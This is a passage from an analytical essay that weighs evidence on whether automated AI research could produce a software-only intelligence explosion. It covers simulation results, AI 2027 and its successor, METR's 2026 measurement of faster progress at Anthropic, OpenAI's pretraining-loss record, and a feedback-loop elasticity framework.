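| Training runs must get shorter | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
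| Gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |
| Constant pace after the initial jump | 60% | 17% | 21% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same without any acceleration. Fitting six years of software progress into one requires an average pace six times the old one, and 60% of the values for the initial speed-up are already higher than that. The 60% therefore mainly reflects the initial speed-up, not the probability that AI progress feeds on itself. Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress and ten years' progress is impossible without it.

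A shortage of experiments would also have its first effect on the initial speed-up. The simulation sets ρ at 0, so research has no maximum speed. If ρ instead had the value estimated for manufacturing, and labour and compute had equal weights, research could never go more than about six times as fast as today, and three years of progress in one year would be just out of reach.

The simulation also leaves out the difficulty of producing better training data, which Forethought expects to slow an explosion without stopping it. If data problems halved the pace throughout, making three years of progress in one year at a constant pace would require an initial speed-up of at least 12. Only 35% of the simulation's values for the initial speed-up are that high.

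In the "gradual automation" variant, AI speeds up research more and more over five years before automating it fully. This avoids the awkward, huge speed-up that arrives all at once in the main simulation. The variant's higher probabilities probably come from more favourable inputs. Because it starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden raise the median r to 1.7 and add three orders of magnitude to the distance from the limit.

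### How much room does software have?

Software improvement on fixed hardware must eventually reach a limit, since no program will make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first fully automated researchers will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from that limit. They call this a "massive remaining uncertainty".

One estimate of how far progress could go compares AI with people. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations while it learns over a lifetime. If training the first automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, people learn about 10,000 times as efficiently, which suggests that AI could improve by at least four orders of magnitude. Because both numbers are uncertain, the estimate is given as a range of two to six orders of magnitude. The more compute it takes to train the first such system, the more room there is for improvement.

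They then guess how far human learning is from the best possible:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on the brain's design | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able | 3 to 10 times |
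| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that some gains might overlap, so they lowered the top of the range to 10.

The largest number in the table comes from Chinchilla scaling, the rule that a model should have about 20 pieces of training data for each parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the rule calls for about 2 × 10^15 pieces of data. A person who takes in one piece a second for 30 years learns from only about 10^9. By this standard the brain is far too large for its experience, and a smaller one that learned for much longer could match it with about 30,000 times less computation.

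Tillman doubts this estimate. According to the description of his November 2026 Forethought podcast episode with Davidson, the estimate implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. The rule was fitted to language models that predict text, and nobody knows whether it applies to brains. Davidson and Houlden acknowledged that the brain might scale quite differently.

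Without this item, the other six still multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, close to the simulation's range of 4 to 10, although there would then be no allowance for overlap. But those six are also guesses, and most of them are not based on any measurement.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. This isn't independent support, because the estimate uses Davidson and Houlden's figures for the gap between human learning and the limit. The paper also estimates about six orders of magnitude of improvement from chip technology and five from building more chips with energy captured on Earth, so software would have about as much room for improvement as both kinds of hardware progress combined.

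The historical record offers little support for such large numbers. The biggest gain Davidson and Houlden found in Epoch's data was a hundredfold fall, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Progress might also stall long before it reached any fundamental limit. Ord lists several obstacles that could come first, including gaps in the training data and the limits of neural networks as a method.

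The distance to the limit has little effect on the chance of making three years of progress in one year, since even the lowest value in the range allows six, but it strongly affects the chance of making ten. Ten is impossible in the 40% of runs where the limit is less than ten years of progress away. The result also depends on how r declines. Davidson and Houlden assume a steady fall, but they say r could drop much sooner if large improvements need large experiments, or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

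### Would training runs set the pace?

A company has to finish a training run before most new methods can help with its research. At the simulation's median pace, software would double about ten times during a 100-day run. Two doublings of software correspond to about one doubling of training efficiency, so training efficiency would double about five times during the run. The company would then be designing its next model with help from one trained using methods about 30 times less efficient than the latest ones.

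Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) concludes that this delay would slow an explosion but not prevent one. A company can use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of making the next model more capable. Cutting a run from 100 days to 10 on the same chips requires a tenfold gain in training efficiency, or 3.3 doublings. At the simulation's median pace, those doublings would take about ten weeks.

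Davidson and Houlden include this in one of their variants. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the company gives up one doubling of software to halve its training time. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five doublings of software, it now doubles after every six. As the table above shows, this hardly changes the results. Giving up one doubling may be too little, because by their own conversion a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of software. But giving up two would only raise the six doublings to seven, so progress would still accelerate.

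The length of the first run matters more. In a spreadsheet model from *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch*, an explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Unless the inputs are very extreme, the whole explosion takes more than ten months with a 100-day first run and more than seven with a 30-day one. The delay is smaller if companies have shortened their training runs before full automation.

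These results cast doubt on the simulation's estimate of a 41% chance of three years of progress in four months. A company whose training runs take 100 days could complete only one in that time. It would have to get most of the progress from changes that don't require a new model, such as training an existing model further or building better tools around it.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can shorten every part of the cycle without limit. An AI system can redesign the tools around itself within seconds, but those gains would soon run out unless the model improved too, and pretraining a new model takes months. If each cycle has a minimum length and multiplies capabilities by a constant factor, progress accelerates only until cycles reach that minimum. It then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate and eventually levels off.

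A constant tenfold speed-up could still be dangerous because, as Ord points out, it would bring a decade of progress every year. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### AI 2027 and its successor

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a different method for AI 2027. They divided the path to superintelligence into steps, guessed how long people alone would need for each step on fixed hardware, and then estimated how much AI would speed up each one.

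| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the best human programmers | 5 times | 4 years (15% chance of none) |
| Matches the best human AI researchers | 25 times | 19 years |
| Far better than any human AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
| Far better than the best people at every mental task | 2,000 times | – |

One step requires 19 years of human work, which would take about nine months at 25 times the normal pace or four weeks at 250 times. The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 times during that step, and the median dates for the milestones at its start and end are four months apart. The median forecast for the whole path, with no increase in training compute, was about a year.

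The numbers for the later steps are extremely uncertain. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. In a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden find that their own simulation gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project's successor to that forecast, predicts slower progress. It gives a 38% chance that AI will get from superhuman programming to superintelligence as fast as in AI 2027's median forecast. In that forecast, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 70% as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if the only thing that improves is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning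 from them. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

Most of the change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability in other areas. This approach avoids one of the weakest steps in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the conversion of every gain in ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers. But it relies on AI improving at choosing experiments about as fast as it has improved at other things.

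The full model also lets compute grow, so its overall forecasts aren't for a software-only explosion. The closest equivalent is the 38% of simulations in which taste alone makes the doublings shorter. Using his own inputs, Lifland got a 26% chance that AI would go from fully automated programming to superintelligence within a year. He raised this to 30% in his overall judgement, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

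### Comparing the probabilities

Several people in the debate have stated probabilities, but for different events.

| Source | Date | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Early 2025 | About 50% | Software alone could raise effective compute more than 500-fold above the existing trend |
| Davidson | April 2025, updated in May | 10–40% | Effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware |
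| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | About 60% and 20% | Three and ten years of AI progress within one year, after full automation on fixed compute |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | 38% | Better research taste alone makes successive doublings of research speed shorter |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | 2026 | About 15% | Software improves 100,000-fold in a year |

Greenblatt's event is the easiest to satisfy because he set no deadline and required a 500-fold gain, which is less than three orders of magnitude. He was also estimating whether such an explosion is feasible, and it could be feasible even if companies bought so many chips that nobody ever saw software cause one alone.

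Davidson's five orders of magnitude equal five years of AI progress at a tenfold gain per year. Five years lies between the two thresholds in his later simulation with Houlden, so the simulation's probability for that much progress must be between 18% and 57%. His earlier estimate of 10–40% overlaps with this range but is lower overall. This may be partly because the earlier estimate allows for a hard limit from compute, which the simulation leaves out.

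Ho's 15% falls within Davidson's range, but their views differ more than this suggests. Ho believes software already improves about tenfold a year, so a 100,000-fold gain would be five years of software progress in one. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, it would be ten years, because software contributes only half of a tenfold yearly gain, or about 3.2-fold. Ho therefore gives a low probability to an acceleration that is smaller by his estimate than by theirs. He also doesn't specify that hardware stays fixed, which should make the event more likely. His main reason for the low probability is that he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, though he thinks automating research would definitely speed up progress.

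Davidson wrote in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that he found it hard to know whether he disagreed with Epoch's overall conclusion. Even at the low end of his range, he gives a one-in-ten chance of five years of AI progress in one year with no new chips.

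## Does the acceleration of 2026 show that the loop sustains itself?

AI progress sped up in 2026 while AI was taking over more of the research. This could be the start of an explosion, or a one-time boost that fades as ideas get harder to find. The evidence that progress became faster is strong, and there is reasonable evidence that AI caused much of the increase. But the claim that progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware, which depends on r and the compute share, remains almost untested because companies kept adding chips all year.

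### How much faster is progress?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They also saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, and the test scores of unreleased models, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

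METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

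Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise improved at the old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account.

OpenAI's evidence is its record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any fine-tuning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports it as log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and a perfect one would score 0.

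GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to OpenAI figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes METR's analysis of 13 models' loss on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

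The change is more striking than it looks, because loss normally gets harder to reduce. On the usual scaling curves, loss approaches a floor, L₀, as effective compute C grows:

L = L₀ + k · C^(−α)

rate at which L falls = α · (L − L₀) · growth rate of C

As L gets closer to L₀, the same growth in effective compute reduces L by less. If OpenAI's models follow such a curve, the logarithm of the effective compute behind their pretraining must have started to grow more than seven times as fast.

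But pretraining had been improving very slowly before this sevenfold speed-up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason before answering. If pretraining had contributed a sixth of earlier progress and everything else continued at the same pace, a sevenfold speed-up in pretraining would only double the overall rate of progress.

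The shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact. Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The newer method usually produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, later models would look worse than they are, and some of the flat period would not be real. The change couldn't explain the rapid fall in loss from GPT-5.3 onwards unless OpenAI changed the method again.

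*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI's proposal that companies use loss to set common limits on AI development. He objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

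Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence of how much improvement is not reflected in loss. Among downloadable reasoning models whose base versions had the same loss, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35–75%).

Loss also doesn't distinguish better software from more compute, since a company can lower it with a larger training run and no new ideas. GPT-4.5, for example, was unusually large and scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining is improving faster, but outsiders can't work out how much of the acceleration came from software without knowing the training compute behind each model.

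### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR, which had access to Anthropic's figures for training compute, is confident that faster growth in that compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, because much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

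Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. In a confidential version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

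The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the threshold is crossed when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

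Other evidence comes from what employees produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that each researcher's effective output must still have more than doubled if the code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in research and the other inputs stay the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with his conclusion.

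AI may also be getting better at choosing which research to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This matters for the dispute over compute because a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips.

These measurements make it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but they don't show whether the speed-up is large enough to sustain itself.

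### When is a loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI development as a network in which each quantity affects others. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. To find the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities of its links.

Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability helps researchers find improvements 0.3% faster. The strength of this loop is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, because they can provide useful tools or use up the easy ideas. If 1% better algorithms directly speed up the search by 0.5%, the total is 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1. This is above 1, so software improvement sustains its own acceleration. If the direct effect were only 0.2%, the total would be 0.8 and progress would slow down.

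In the notation of Jones's equation, the direct link is 1 − β. The condition can therefore be written as:

(1 − β) + λ · e · c > 1, or equivalently r · e · c > 1

Here c is the effect of software efficiency on capability, and e is the effect of capability on research effort. If e · c equals 1, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, and the condition reduces to the usual one, r > 1. The advantage of this version is that e and c can be measured separately.

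Cunningham and colleagues define capability so that one more ECI point raises its natural logarithm by 1. Across past models, c is about 6.5, so tripling effective compute adds about seven points. Their rough estimate of r is 1. The loop can then sustain acceleration only if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

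To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Spreading that increase over 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, roughly half of what is needed.

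The 9% is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helps Anthropic as much as having every employee work four times as fast. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that people answer such questions unreliably. Moreover, the fourfold gain applies to people's work, but research also needs experiments. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, quadrupling it raises that effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point instead of 9%.

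The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on a disputed estimate of how fast software improves. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. A gain of 9%, which is too small under the 15% threshold, would then be enough.

### Do later measurements change the 9%?

METR's assessment allows an estimate of the gain based on actual progress instead of a survey. Suppose that software and compute each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress, that overall progress has since doubled, and that AI caused 80% of the increase. If the contribution from compute hasn't changed, AI has made software progress about 2.6 times as fast.

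The table converts this into a gain per ECI point, using the same 16 points. The last two rows are new calculations.

| Evidence | Increase in research effort | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, taken at face value | 4-fold | 9% |
| Staff survey, with labour's weight at one third | 1.6-fold | 3% |
| METR's assessment, with λ = 1 | 2.6-fold | 6% |
| METR's assessment, with λ = 0.5 | 6.8-fold | 12% |

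If λ is 0.5, the same speed-up requires a larger increase in effort, so AI must have contributed more. The average gain is below 15% in either case, although the higher of the two gains would exceed a threshold of 7%.

These are averages since early 2025, and the latest models may add much more than the earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to rise over time, noting that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's view that AI contributed less in late 2025 than it does now is consistent with this. If the whole 2.6-fold increase had come from the last six points, the gain would reach 15% a point with λ at 1. The loop may therefore have become strong enough to sustain itself, but the later measurements don't show that it has.

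However, AI's contribution depends on how many copies a company runs as well as on how capable they are. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 of agent use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. If a similar increase at Anthropic caused part of the speed-up, the gain from better models is smaller than the table suggests.

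### Would progress keep accelerating without new chips?

METR found that compute growing *faster* doesn't explain the acceleration, but this doesn't show that progress no longer needs compute to grow. In the example above, compute and software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total has doubled to four units and compute still contributes one, software contributes three. Freezing the supply of chips would immediately remove compute's unit, leaving progress 50% faster than it used to be. Software progress would then also lose the growth in experiments and training run size that may have supported it.

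Companies have also made AI more useful by giving it more chips. A company can raise the share of its research compute that runs agents from 0.1% to 10%, but it can't repeat that hundredfold increase. On fixed hardware, each chip that runs an agent is unavailable for experiments. Once the company has reassigned its chips, research effort can keep growing only if software improves.

As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up even if r is well below 1, but this acceleration ends when no tasks are left to automate. The progress of 2026 is therefore compatible with either a later explosion or a fizzle. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it compounds on fixed hardware depends on r and the compute share.

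METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This counts against sceptics who expected research to hit a limit almost immediately. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, and the company's supply of compute will probably keep growing during that year.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how fixed hardware could stop progress. Suppose that capability C depends on software efficiency A and training compute T in this way:

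C = min(A, T) · T

Better software raises capability only until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² no matter how much the algorithms improve, because a company needs larger training runs to benefit from the improvements. As long as compute keeps growing, past data might look much the same whether or not the world works this way.

They also give a reason for optimism about small training runs. Researchers may have found so many improvements that work best at large scale because they knew larger runs were coming. If compute stopped growing, they could look for improvements suited to the chips they had, as many university researchers already do. Past improvements would then have depended on scale partly because researchers chose to look for that kind, and r on fixed hardware would be higher than one would infer from the historical record. But no one knows how many improvements suited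 to fixed hardware exist.

In the model, AI also makes itself cheaper to run, and this second loop could push the total above 1 even if the main loop is too weak. The second loop seems to add little at present, because the agents' progress in METR's NanoGPT tests roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

### Can success in mathematics predict success in AI research?

Patel was among those who changed their minds in 2026. Early in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

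His main new reason is mathematics. In 2024, AI could solve hardly any high-school competition problems. Two years later it had produced hundreds of important results and solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities.

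He argues that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics as well as prove things, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel also thinks many advances combine existing ideas, which AI does very well. His example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

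This is a strong argument that AI will soon supply a great deal of cognitive labour for research. It is weaker evidence about the compute share. A computer can check a formal proof without training a new model, so a mathematical AI can still be practical if it fails very often. A company that tested thousands of ideas for training AI would use up experiment compute on every idea that failed.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how large the experiments need to be. The transformer is a favourable case for Patel because its advantage showed in tiny training runs, and AI researchers could have tested thousands of such ideas. Mathematics is a much worse guide to improvements that appear only in large runs, because it has no proofs that hold for small numbers but take months of computing to check for large ones.

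Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make it useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities alone can keep the loop going. AI might therefore improve faster at programming, mathematics and optimisation than at work whose results are hard to check.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the benefit they get from better algorithms must not shrink too quickly. Suppose the narrow loop has a total strength of 1.2, but each 1% gain in software efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capabilities to efficiency by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9. Algorithms would improve ever faster while the growth of broad capabilities slowed. METR's assessment covers mostly well-specified tasks, so it can't rule this out. But a narrow system might invent a way for AI to learn from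 far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

Patel's conclusion depends on both AI research and its results resembling mathematics. If the research does but its results don't, AI could transform its own training methods long before it matched the best experts in every field.

### What could companies publish?

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could share, some of which correspond directly to the disputed numbers.

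| Disputed number | Useful information |
|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | Training compute of models since 2024, and software efficiency measured at several scales |
| Growth of research effort | Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and AI agents, with an index of how their prices have changed |
| Effect of capability on research, e | The share of technical advances made by AI, and trials that compare researchers who use better and worse models |
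| Compute share and σ | Managers' estimates of progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both |

Data on how much companies spend on AI agents would be especially useful, because almost none is public. Without it, nobody outside a company can tell whether progress doubled after a small increase in research effort, which would suggest a high r, or an enormous one, which would suggest a low r.

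The survey of managers would be cheap, and it could help estimate the compute share. If managers expected much more from doubling compute than from doubling staff, that would suggest a high share. The survey would reveal little about σ, because doubling labour has almost the same effect whether σ is 1 or 0.7.
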